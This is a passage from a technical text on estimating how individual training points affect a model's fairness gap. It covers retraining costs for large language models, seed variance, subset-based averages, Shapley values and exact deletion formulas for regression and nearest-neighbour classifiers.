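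### Large language models

Retraining a large language model even once is expensive. The developers of the Olmo 3 models released their training data, so an outsider could in principle delete one document and retrain. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), training the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $2.75 million.

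Measuring how each of three documents affects the way this model treats men and women would take three more training runs, which would occupy the cluster for 168 days and cost about 8.3 million dollars. Repeat runs could be shorter and cost less, because part of the original 56 days was spent comparing settings. But the first stage of training alone, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 44.5 days and about 977,000 GPU-hours, so repeating just that stage would cost nearly 2 million dollars for each document removed.

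Scoring a million documents at the full price would take 153,000 years on the same cluster and cost 2.75 trillion dollars. A million is also far too low a count, since one source of the training data, a collection of scientific documents, contains 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each.

Retraining the largest models takes even more compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a base model with about a trillion parameters, which the company trained on 30 trillion tokens using roughly 8,000 GPUs. According to notes on that model in *MAI-1*, the main training phase took about 510 hours, or some 3.8 million GPU-hours of actual training. Repeating that phase without one training point would occupy all of those GPUs for about three weeks.

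Retraining costs less if the deleted example belongs to a late stage of training, because the earlier stages don't have to be repeated. Olmo 3's first fine-tuning stage, which trains the model on examples of good answers, took 36 hours on 256 GPUs for each setting the developers tried. That is about 9,200 GPU-hours, or 18,000 dollars. Repeating this stage for 1,000 deletions would cost about 18 million dollars, plus the cost of repeating the later stages each time.

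### Running deletions in parallel

The runs are independent, so an analyst with enough machines can do them in parallel. With 100 GPUs, the 347 days in the table become about three and a half. The total is still about 8,300 GPU-hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the price used for Olmo 3. A company might well pay that once for an important model, but would hesitate to pay it after every update.

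Even if the analyst does all the retraining runs in parallel, the wait is at least as long as one run. This hardly matters for a model that trains in ten minutes, but for Olmo 3 one run takes 56 days.

### Starting from the trained model

Deleting one point out of 50,000 usually changes a model very little, so retraining from random starting parameters seems wasteful. A warm start instead continues training the finished model without the deleted point. The ordinary method, called a cold start, retrains from the original starting parameters.

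Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the two reach the same model if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this condition. Neural networks usually don't, and when a network has more parameters than training points, many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well. The model that training produces then depends on the parameters it started from.

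For example, a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$. Training minimises the squared error by gradient descent, starting from $a = b = 0$. The training data are two people with features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both with label 1. Training on both gives $a = b = 1$.

If we delete the second person, a cold start learns $a = 1$ from the first person and leaves $b$ at 0, because nothing in the remaining data affects it. A warm start begins at $a = b = 1$, where the error on the first person is already zero, so the parameters never move. For a new applicant with features $(0, 1)$, the cold-started model predicts 0 and the warm-started model predicts 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the warm-started model accepts the applicant. The warm start would give the deleted person an influence of exactly zero on any fairness gap, even if the true $D_i$ is large.

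Real networks show the same dependence on the starting point. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image network on half of CIFAR-10, then continued training it on the full dataset. This warm-started network reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out pictures, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the full dataset from random parameters. With the same optimiser, warm-starting lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by only half a percentage point. They also found settings at which warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but those networks took about as long to train and seemed no longer to depend on their starting point.

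Ash and Adams added thousands of images, so their accuracy figures don't directly apply to leave-one-out retraining, which removes a single point. Bae and colleagues tested 20 random single-point deletions per model and compared the outputs after cold and warm starts. The differences were very small for penalised logistic regression and much larger for neural networks. Their warm-start runs, which began from the trained model, used half as many passes through the data as the original training, so they roughly halved the computation in that set-up.

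If the original training stopped before the loss reached its minimum, as it often does, continuing it changes the model even when the analyst deletes nothing. One remedy is to continue training on all $n$ points for the same number of steps and compare each deletion run to this control. This requires only one extra run, but the scores then apply to a model trained for longer than the one in use.

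### Keeping the models

An analyst who trains all $n+1$ models can discard each one after measuring its gap, or store them all. Storing them takes space for about $np$ numbers, where $p$ is the number of parameters in each model. The analyst can then compute $D_i$ for another fairness gap, threshold or evaluation set without more training, using only new predictions from each model. This is very useful for fairness, because the choice of gap is often disputed and may change after the analysis has begun.

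Storing the retrained models takes little space if they are small. For a logistic regression with 100 parameters at four bytes each, 48,000 copies take about 19 megabytes. Jordan's fastest network has 1.97 million parameters, so 50,000 copies would take about 394 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary large disk. A 32-billion-parameter language model takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million copies would take 64 petabytes.

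Storing each model's predicted probabilities for the evaluation set often takes less space than storing the models. With 10,000 people in that set, 50,000 models produce 500 million probabilities, or about 2 gigabytes. The analyst can compute any of the four gaps from these probabilities at any threshold, but needs the saved models, or has to retrain them, to use a new evaluation set.

### Scoring only a sample

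The obvious way to save time is to score fewer points. At ten minutes per run, 500 deletions take three and a half days instead of most of a year. Nearly everyone who retrains without single points does something like this, including Black and Fredrikson. *LoRIF* removed 50 of the 1,024 training sequences and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 runs. Covering all 1,024 would have taken 51,250.

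A random sample of training points gives a reasonable estimate of typical influence, and we can use it to check whether a faster method agrees with retraining. Finding the few points with large effects is much harder. In the lender's data, only one of the six points has a non-zero score, so a random sample of three would miss it half the time.

The chances of finding the influential points are worse in a large dataset. Suppose 10 of 48,000 points have a large influence on the gap. If the analyst scores a random fraction $q$ of the points, the chance of missing all ten is about $(1-q)^{10}$. Scoring 1% of the data, or 480 points, misses all ten about 90% of the time. The analyst would have to score about 12,400 points for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 99.5% of the dataset for the same chance of finding all ten.

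Large effects are rarer in some datasets than in others. Bhatt and colleagues estimated the influence of every training point in COMPAS without retraining for each, and removed the 10% that seemed to contribute most to unfairness. Unfairness on the training data fell by almost 70%, while accuracy fell by only 2%. If harmful points are that common, a sample of 100 will contain about ten. But testing only the sample won't identify the hundreds of others, which an analyst would need to find to repair the data.

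### Pairs and larger sets

Single deletions can also miss points that matter only together, such as the two copies of the 10 in the lender's data. The direct remedy is to delete every pair and retrain. From $n$ points there are

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which for 48,000 points is about 1.15 billion. At the assumed one second per run, the 13 hours for single points become 36 years. Triples number about 18 trillion and would take 584,000 years. The number of all possible subsets, $2^{48{,}000}$, has 14,450 digits.

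On a small dataset, it can be feasible to retrain without each pair of points. German Credit's 1,000 points form 499,500 pairs, which would take about six days at one second per retraining. For larger datasets, analysts have to restrict the search or estimate the effects without retraining. The Gopher system saves much of its time by estimating, as a later section shows.

Another way to restrict the search is to make it greedy, which means scoring every point, deleting the one whose removal narrows the gap most, and scoring the rest again. Removing ten points from 48,000 this way takes about 480,000 runs, or five and a half days at one second each. That is practical for a small model, but each round tests only single deletions, so nothing would lead the search to pick either copy of the 10.

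## Random variation between training runs, and averages over random subsets

The totals in the previous section count one training run per deletion. One run is enough when training always gives the same result, as it does for the small lender's threshold and for penalised logistic regression trained to its minimum. But training most neural networks twice on the same data usually gives two different models with different fairness gaps. A difference between a run with point $i$ and a run without it may therefore be due to the point or to chance.

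### How chance enters a training run

Nearly all neural-network training programs draw the starting parameters at random and shuffle the training points before every pass through the data (an epoch). Each step then uses one small batch of points. Some procedures add dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. A number called the seed determines all these random choices, so an analyst can repeat them, although graphics processors may still round sums differently from run to run.

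A model with a single parameter $\theta$ illustrates how the effect of the starting value differs from that of the data order. The model predicts $\theta$ for everyone. It is trained on two people, one with label 1 and one with label 0, and each step moves $\theta$ halfway towards one person's label. A pass turns $\theta$ into $\theta/4 + 1/4$ if it ends with the label-0 person, and into $\theta/4 + 1/2$ if it ends with the label-1 person. The weight of the starting value shrinks by a factor of four in every pass and is below 0.1% after five. The order of the last pass keeps its full effect however long training continues. After many passes, $\theta$ lies between 0.33 and 0.42 if the label-0 person came last, and between 0.58 and 0.67 if the label-1 person did. With a threshold of 0.5, the last shuffle therefore determines whether the model accepts everyone or no one. Smaller steps would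 weaken the effect of the order.

### How far fairness gaps move between runs

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that real networks behave in much the same way. Their main task was to predict which of 195,665 Californians earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained a small network for 300 epochs in each of 150 runs. The starting parameters and the data order both varied in 50 runs, only the starting parameters varied in another 50, and only the data order varied in the remaining 50. They measured fairness by average odds, which is half the equalized odds gap defined earlier.

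The fairness gap varied widely between runs when both the starting parameters and the data order changed, and just as widely when only the order changed. It varied much less when only the starting parameters changed. From epoch 100 to epoch 300, the gaps of runs with the same data order but different starting parameters had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same starting parameters but different orders. Results were similar on a second census task and a set of celebrity photographs, and for the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps.

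The last few batches of training affect the fairness gap most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained each for one more epoch with the data in the same order, after which their gaps were close together. Training longer doesn't stabilize the gap, which never settled in a run of 3,000 epochs.

Overall performance varied far less than the gap because the groups differ in size. Women earning more than $50,000 were the smallest of the four combinations of sex and label, and the share of them whose prediction changed at some point between epochs was almost twice that of any other combination. These changes hardly affect overall accuracy because the group is a small part of the evaluation set, but they strongly affect the true positive rate for women, which is calculated only from this group.

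Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured the same problem in a much larger speech recognition model. They fine-tuned it on 460 hours of recordings with six different seeds. They defined the fairness gap as the difference in word error rate between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Its standard deviation across the seeds was 0.108. Every run began from the same parameters, so the seed could affect the gap only through data order and dropout, and turning dropout off left 78% of the spread in place. They calculated that the gaps of two systems, each trained once, would have to differ by more than 0.30 to exceed the variation from the seed alone.

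They compared the seed's effect with that of a deliberate design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for more of the variation in the gender and age gaps, where the seed's share was 9.4% and 4.9%. The ethnicity figure is probably too high, because the plan was to keep it as the main result only if the seed's effect was large enough. The seed mattered less relative to compression when the training data was larger and more varied. It had more effect than compression on 23 of 30 combinations of group and measure with 460 hours of data, but on only 6 with 960 hours.

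An ordinary test on held-out recordings similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. Resampling the evaluation set, the usual way of estimating a margin of error, also understates the uncertainty. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, it gave an interval 1.76 points wide, while the results from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points.

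### Fixed-run and average influence

Write $\xi$ for all the random choices in a training run, $Z$ for the training data, and $F(Z, \xi)$ for the resulting fairness gap. Fixed-run influence keeps the random choices the same on both sides:

$$D_i(\xi) = F(Z_{-i}, \xi) - F(Z, \xi)$$

Average influence takes the mean over them:

$$\bar{D}_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[F(Z_{-i}, \xi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[F(Z, \xi)\right]$$

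The average influence is also the mean of all the fixed-run influences. A regulator would need the fixed-run influence to determine whether the model a bank is using would have had a smaller gap without a certain record. The bank would use the average influence to predict the effect of deleting that record before it trains next year's model with a new seed.

In the example with two people, suppose we delete the one with label 0. The retrained model accepts everyone. If the deleted person came last in the final shuffle, the original model accepted no one, so the deletion raises the acceptance rate by 1. If that person came first, the original model already accepted everyone, so the acceptance rate doesn't change. The fixed-run influence on the acceptance rate is therefore either 1 or 0, and the average influence is 0.5.

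The argument for fixed-run influence is that people are affected by one particular model, and a complaint concerns that model. If the software repeats its random choices exactly, measuring this influence also takes only one extra training run per point and no statistics. The MAGIC method, explained in a later section, estimates it without that extra run.

The objection to a fixed-run effect is that it may reflect one accidental training path. Deleting a record changes one batch slightly, every later step then starts from slightly different parameters, and the differences can grow. The final fairness gap may differ mostly because of this divergence, and another seed could give the opposite sign. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues on similar grounds that a method should predict the distribution of models that retraining would give, not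 one exact model. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention that only the average can matter to someone who plants harmful records in a dataset, because that person can't know which seed the developer will use.

The average over training runs seems the better target for deciding which records to delete, since the next model will come from a new run. But an average can hide changes in the spread. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point moved the average output most, while removing a different point changed the distribution of outputs most. Removing the second point made the outputs vary much more between retrained models.

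Changes in spread matter for fairness because $F$ is an absolute value. Suppose the signed gap is normally distributed across runs, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The groups fare equally on average, but the average absolute gap is about 0.016. A training point that reduces the spread will lower the average absolute gap without favouring either group.

### How many repeats an average needs

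Suppose an analyst trains $R$ models with point $i$ and $R$ models without it, each with new random choices. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gap between runs and $d$ the size of the true average influence. Each of the two averages has variance $s^2/R$, so their difference has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/R}$. For the true effect to equal two standard errors,

$$d = 2s\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}} \quad\text{and so}\quad R = 8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

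With $s = 0.02$ and $d = 0.0002$, $s/d$ is 100 and $R$ is 80,000 on each side. An effect of that size is reasonable to consider. In ProPublica's table, one changed decision moves the demographic parity gap by 0.0003 or 0.0004, so $d$ would correspond to one changed decision in roughly every second run.

The same runs on the full data can be used for every point, so the analyst needs to do a large number of them only once. Each deletion then needs about $4(s/d)^2$ runs, or 40,000. At one second per run, the deletions for 48,000 training points would take 61 years, compared with 13 hours in the previous section.

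Two standard errors is also a low threshold. If the true effect is $d$, the estimate will fall below the threshold about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing it takes about twice as many runs. Among 48,000 points with no influence, about 2,200 would pass the threshold by chance.

The speech model's gap has a standard deviation of 0.108 between fine-tuning runs, so detecting a recording that changes the gap by 0.001 would take about 93,000 runs with the recording and as many without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating every point's influence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs. For 50,000 points and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is on the order of 5 million.

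An analyst can reduce the number of runs needed by using the same seeds with and without the point and averaging the fixed-run influences. If the gaps of the paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, $8(1-\rho)(s/d)^2$ pairs are enough. If deleting a point disturbed the gap no more than changing the starting parameters did in the experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, $\rho$ would be about 0.94 and the analyst would need 4,800 pairs. They didn't measure the correlation after a deletion, though, and it is presumably lower for large networks whose training paths separate quickly.

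Measuring the gap after many epochs of the same run may also reduce the computation needed. Ganesh and colleagues compared the gaps from 200 separate runs with those from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run and could not tell the two distributions apart. They suggest using a single run in place of many when studying how much fairness varies. This is riskier for leave-one-out influence. If just 1% of the variance were shared by all epochs of a run, averaging over 200 epochs would be only as precise as averaging over about 67 separate runs, and their comparison was too coarse to detect so small a share.

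Repeating only a cheap final stage is no substitute for training from the beginning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, a study of methods that try to remove data from a finished model without full retraining. With $I$ trained models and $J$ removal runs from each, the variance of the average result is

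$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{removal}}}{J}\right)$$

Increasing $J$ does not change the first term. One of the methods they tested always gives the same result from the same trained model, but across 75 training seeds, its accuracy on the data it was supposed to forget had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. An analyst who estimates influence by warm-starting from one trained model faces the same limit.

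An experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggests that single training points can have a measurable effect on a neural network. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, deleted single training points, and retrained with many seeds, chosen independently for the original and retrained models. They then compared the network's output for one fixed input with predictions from a method that follows a point's effect through training. With single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the deleted points was close to zero. With averages over many runs, it rose with the number of seeds and approached 90% with hundreds of them. The effects were real but too small to detect from one run per deletion. The experiment measured a continuous output, and a fairness gap built from yes-or-no decisions may well need more runs.

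### Comparing models trained on random subsets

Repeating every deletion thousands of times is wasteful, because each run gives information about only one point. Feldman and Zhang instead get information about every point from each run by training $K$ models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each point is in the training data of about 70% of the models, and the analyst compares these models with the rest, which were trained without it.

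Feldman and Zhang applied this to the accuracy on single test examples, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the same comparison works for other measures. For a fairness gap, let $Z_k$ be the $k$th subset and $K_i$ the number of subsets that contain point $i$. With the same order of subtraction as in $D_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{D}_i = \frac{1}{K-K_i}\sum_{k:\, i \notin Z_k} F(Z_k) \; - \; \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k:\, i \in Z_k} F(Z_k)$$

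If $s$ is now the standard deviation of the gap across the subset models, the standard error is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.3K} + \frac{1}{0.7K}} \approx s\sqrt{\frac{4.76}{K}}$$

Setting two standard errors equal to $d$ gives about $19(s/d)^2$ models. For $s = 0.02$ and $d = 0.0002$, that is 190,000 models, more than the 40,000 needed for a single point by leave-one-out, but they cover every training point at once. At one second per run, training them takes just over two days instead of 61 years. The value of $s$ will be somewhat larger than before, because the models differ in their data as well as in their random choices.

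Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). For a fairness gap with $s = 0.02$, 4,000 models give a standard error of about 0.0007. That is small enough to detect a point that moves the gap by 0.002, but not one that moves it by 0.0002.

They considered direct leave-one-out estimation infeasible, so their evidence that the estimates are accurate is indirect. On CIFAR-100 they made the estimates twice, with 2,000 models each time, and listed the pairs in which a training picture was estimated to strongly affect accuracy on a test picture. About 82% of the pairs on each list were also on the other. They then removed all the training pictures in such pairs and retrained 100 times. Average accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, while overall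 accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. The removed pictures clearly mattered as a group, but this doesn't test the score of any one of them.

On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 strongly affected test pictures were strongly affected by only one training picture. Feldman and Zhang's explanation is that some kinds of example are rare, so a network can learn them only from the few instances it has seen. They didn't measure fairness, but if people from a small group are rare examples in this sense, one person's record could noticeably change how a model treats similar people.

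Feldman and Zhang tried training the whole network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This made training 720 times faster, but it found only 38 pictures whose own presence in the training data strongly affected whether the network classified them correctly, compared with 18,099 under full training. The method failed because the earlier layers had already learned from every picture, including those left out of the subset.

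Even with unlimited models, $\hat{D}_i$ converges to the average effect of removing point $i$ from a random training set of about $0.7n$ points, rather than from the full data. A point often matters more in the smaller set because fewer similar records accompany it. The models trained with point $i$ also have one fewer of the other points than the models trained without it, which is negligible for large $n$ but not for a handful of points. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to leave-one-out influence, but they leave each point out less often, which makes the comparison noisier. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

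### Datamodels

Random subsets can also serve as data for a regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the question behind this approach as what to expect from a model trained on an arbitrary subset. Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels, the subject of the 2022 study with 3 million trained networks, answer it with a linear formula. For a fairness gap, the formula would be

$$F(Z_k) \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, \mathbb{1}[j \in Z_k]$$

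where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[j \in Z_k]$ is 1 if point $j$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The analyst trains the $K$ models, records their gaps and fits the weights. Including point $i$ changes the predicted gap by $w_i$, so $-w_i$ estimates the effect of removing it. Usually there are fewer models than training points, and the regression then needs a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

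If every point enters the subsets independently with the same probability, then with unlimited models $-w_i$ equals Feldman and Zhang's difference between averages. With a limited number of models, the regression can be more precise because it accounts for the other points in each subset. It also predicts the gap for subsets nobody has trained on, such as the data without 50 suspicious records. Because the formula is linear, it predicts that the effect of removing two points together is exactly the sum of their separate effects, which is wrong when the points interact.

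### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are training points and the winnings are the fairness gap. The value of point $i$ is its average effect over training sets of every size, from none of the other points to all of them. With the signs of $D_i$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq Z_{-i}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \left[F(T) - F(T \cup \{i\})\right]$$

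The binomial coefficient gives each subset size the same total weight. Leave-one-out influence is the term in which $T$ contains all the other points.

The values suit this purpose for two reasons. They add up to the gap of a model trained on nothing minus the gap of the full model, so each value is a share of a total. Two points that have the same effect on every subset also get the same value, so identical copies share the credit.

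The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms, and each needs two trained models. A common approximation adds the points one at a time in random order, training a new model after each addition. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that it usually needs about $n$ such orders, and so about $n^2$ training runs. That is a million runs for German Credit. For 48,000 points it is 2.3 billion runs, which would take 73 years at one second each.

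Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023) avoid training altogether in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*. Their method, FairShap, replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new person by looking at the $k$ most similar people in the training data. For this classifier, Jia and colleagues had found an exact formula for Shapley values. Take one evaluation person with label $y$ and number the training points from nearest to furthest. The contribution $\Phi_i$ of each training point to classifying that person correctly follows from the furthest point inwards:

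$$\Phi_n = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_n = y]}{n}, \qquad \Phi_i = \Phi_{i+1} + \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i = y] - \mathbb{1}[y_{i+1} = y]}{k} \cdot \frac{\min(k, i)}{i}$$

Most of the computation is sorting the training points by distance once for each evaluation person, and each sort takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps. Averaging $\Phi_i$ over the people in one group whose true label is 1 gives the point's contribution to that group's true positive rate. Subtracting the same average for the other group gives its contribution to the equal opportunity gap. These contributions measure the effect of adding a point, so they have the opposite sign to $D_i$. The subtraction works because the Shapley value for a sum of measures is the sum of the Shapley values for each measure. That rule doesn't extend to absolute values, so FairShap uses the signed gap.

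Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver use the values to reweight the training points before training the real model, and they see the values' independence from that model as an advantage. This independence is a drawback for someone asking why a particular model has a gap, because the values describe how a nearest-neighbour classifier would have treated the evaluation set. A logistic regression or a neural network may respond to the same record quite differently.

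Giving very small training sets as much weight as large ones is also questionable. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, so in a large dataset nearly all the weight falls on subsets containing about half the points. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a proof by Wang and Jia that rankings by Banzhaf value withstand random variation in training better than rankings by Shapley value or leave-one-out influence. Feldman and Zhang write that with subsets of half the data their quantity is closely related to the Shapley value, but the average they describe, over all subsets with equal weight, is the Banzhaf value. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley instead favours small subsets, because noise affects the estimates on large ones more. This may be because a single point changes a model less when the subset is larger, which increases $s/d$ in the repeat calculation.

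### The duplicated point again

The lender's data set with two copies of the 10 is small enough to compute both kinds of average exactly. Deleting any one of the seven points leaves the gap at 0.25. A 70 per cent subset has about five of the seven points, and there are 21 subsets of five. Some of the subsets used for the Shapley values contain only one class or nobody. A lender with such data would treat all applicants alike, so the gap for those subsets is 0.

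| Point | Leave-one-out | Subsets of five | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.033 | −0.030 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.033 | −0.022 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.033 | −0.022 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.030 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| 10 (each copy) | 0 | −0.025 | −0.051 |

Both averages give each copy a negative score, because some subsets include it without the other copy, and removing it from those subsets can close the gap. The two copies rank first by Shapley value and together account for 0.10 of the 0.25.

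Averaging over subsets of five separates the copies from the rest less well, because the 5 and the 6 get the same score as the copies. Only two of the 21 subsets have no gap. One lacks both copies of the 10. The other lacks the 5 and the 6, which raises the threshold to 6, so the lender rejects everyone in both groups.

The two averages even differ in sign for the 1, 2 and 3. The Shapley value includes many tiny training sets in which one of these people is the only non-repayer. Adding that person turns a lender who accepts everyone into one who has to set a cutoff, which can create a gap. No bank would train on such data, but the Shapley value gives those subsets as much weight as the realistic ones.

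Deleting one copy of the 10 from the full data has zero effect, which neither average predicts. The subset scores can help the lender choose which records to examine, but the lender would still have to delete both copies and retrain to see the result.

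## Models in which a point can be deleted exactly at low cost

A lender who sets the threshold halfway between two class means can delete a record without retraining. If the lender has stored each class's total and count, it can subtract the record's value from its class total, reduce that class's count by one, and recompute the mean and the threshold. The result is exactly the threshold that retraining would give. Several widely used models have a similar shortcut. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, mention naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines. Researchers first worked out exact deletion for support vector machines to speed up leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each point after training it on all the others.

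### Least squares

Linear regression can serve as a classifier if the lender fits the labels 0 and 1 and accepts anyone whose prediction is above 0.5. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row $x_i^\top$ per training point, and let $y$ be the list of labels. The coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors satisfy

$$X^\top X \hat{\beta} = X^\top y$$

Deleting point $i$ takes one term away from each side:

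$$(X^\top X - x_i x_i^\top)\,\hat{\beta}_{-i} = X^\top y - x_i y_i$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and collecting terms gives

$$X^\top X(\hat{\beta}_{-i} - \hat{\beta}) = -x_i\,(y_i - x_i^\top \hat{\beta}_{-i})$$

The bracket on the right is the error that the new model makes on the deleted point. We don't know the new model yet, but we can get this error from the old one. Multiplying both sides by $x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}$ shows that the old error $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat{\beta}$ is $1 - h_i$ times the new one, where $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$. Therefore

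$$\hat{\beta}_{-i} - \hat{\beta} = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \, e_i}{1 - h_i}$$

The residual $e_i$ measures how badly the full model fits the point. The leverage $h_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how unusual the point's features are. The leverages of all points sum to the number of coefficients. A point with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, which shrinks its residual, and dividing by $1 - h_i$ corrects for this. The factor $(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$ converts the corrected residual into a change in each coefficient. If $h_i = 1$, some combination of coefficients depends on that point alone, so the remaining data do not determine a unique fit.

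Fitting a line to the lender's six original records gives a slope of 0.140 and an intercept of −0.131. The prediction passes 0.5 at a value of 4.5, so this model has the same threshold as the one based on class means. The formula then gives every deletion:

| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | New threshold | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 4.48 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.28 | 4.23 | 0 |
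| 3 | −0.29 | 0.21 | 4.03 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 5.14 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 4.97 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 3.81 | −0.25 |

The 5 has the largest residual, but removing it changes no decisions. The 10 has a smaller residual but by far the highest leverage, and its residual from a line fitted without it is −1.01. Removing the 3 now closes the gap as well, although it had no influence when the lender used class means. The two models make the same decision about every possible applicant, but the training points that influence the gap differ between them.

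Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared errors, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The same derivation works with $X^\top X + \lambda I$ in place of $X^\top X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every leverage is then below 1, so deleting a point always leaves a unique solution. The formula assumes that $\lambda$ stays fixed relative to the sum of the squared errors. If the software uses the average squared error instead, the penalty's weight relative to the sum falls slightly after a deletion, and an exact calculation must use the smaller weight. The formula also doesn't account for changes in data-dependent steps such as rescaling the features.

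### Counting the cost

Computing $X^\top X$ takes about $np^2$ multiplications, and inverting it takes about $p^3$. Brophy and Lowd's version of Adult has 107 columns, so for 48,000 training points the first step takes about 550 million multiplications and the second about a million. Computing $(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$ for every point takes another 550 million. Computing the exact coefficients for all 48,000 deletions therefore takes about as many multiplications as fitting the model twice.

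The fairness gap has no such formula, because it depends on which predictions cross the threshold. After each deletion, the analyst must update the prediction for everyone in the evaluation set. With $m$ people, that takes $mp$ multiplications per deletion and $nmp$ in total, or about 51 billion for an evaluation set of 10,000. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes at most, but it is nearly 50 times the work of finding the coefficients, whereas with full retraining, measuring the gap takes less work than training the model.

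The analyst can skip many of these updates. Deleting point $i$ can't move a person's prediction by more than

$$\frac{|e_i|}{1-h_i}\sqrt{h_i \, h(x)}$$

where $h(x)$ is the leverage formula applied to that person's features. Anyone whose prediction is further than this from 0.5 keeps the same decision.

Logistic regression has no equally simple formula, because the matrix that replaces $X^\top X$ depends on the fitted parameters, which change when a point is deleted. The next section covers influence functions, which give an approximation.

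### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier, the kind of model behind FairShap, has no parameters to fit. Its predicted probability for a new person is the share of the $k$ nearest training points that have label 1. If one of those neighbours disappears, the next nearest point takes its place. For a given person, with the training points numbered from nearest to furthest, deleting point $i$ changes the predicted probability by

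$$\frac{y_{k+1} - y_i}{k} \quad \text{if } i \le k, \qquad \text{and by } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, give the equivalent rule for the share of neighbours whose label is correct.

The fairness gap is computed from yes-or-no decisions, which change only when the vote is close. With $k = 5$, a deletion changes a person's decision from accept to reject if exactly three of the five nearest neighbours have label 1, the deleted point is one of those three, and the sixth-nearest neighbour has label 0. The analyst can go through the evaluation set once, record which deletions would change each person's decision, and add up the changes for each deletion by group. These totals give every $D_i$ exactly.

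As with FairShap, most of the computation is sorting the training points by their distance from each person in the evaluation set. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) describes sorts that take on the order of $n \log n$ steps each. For 48,000 training points and 10,000 people, that is about 7.5 billion steps in total.

Averages over subsets can be much harder to compute for the same classifier. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) proves that computing exact Banzhaf values for yes-or-no predictions is #P-hard in general, so a fast method for every case is very unlikely to exist. It also gives an algorithm that takes on the order of $nk^2$ steps when all neighbours' votes count equally.

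### A nearest-neighbour model as a stand-in

Because these scores take so little computation, some researchers use a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of the model they want to study. Wu and colleagues pass images through a network trained on other images, search for neighbours among the resulting features, and use the scores to value training data for a different model. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the nearest-neighbour classifier's leave-one-out rankings resemble those from retraining.

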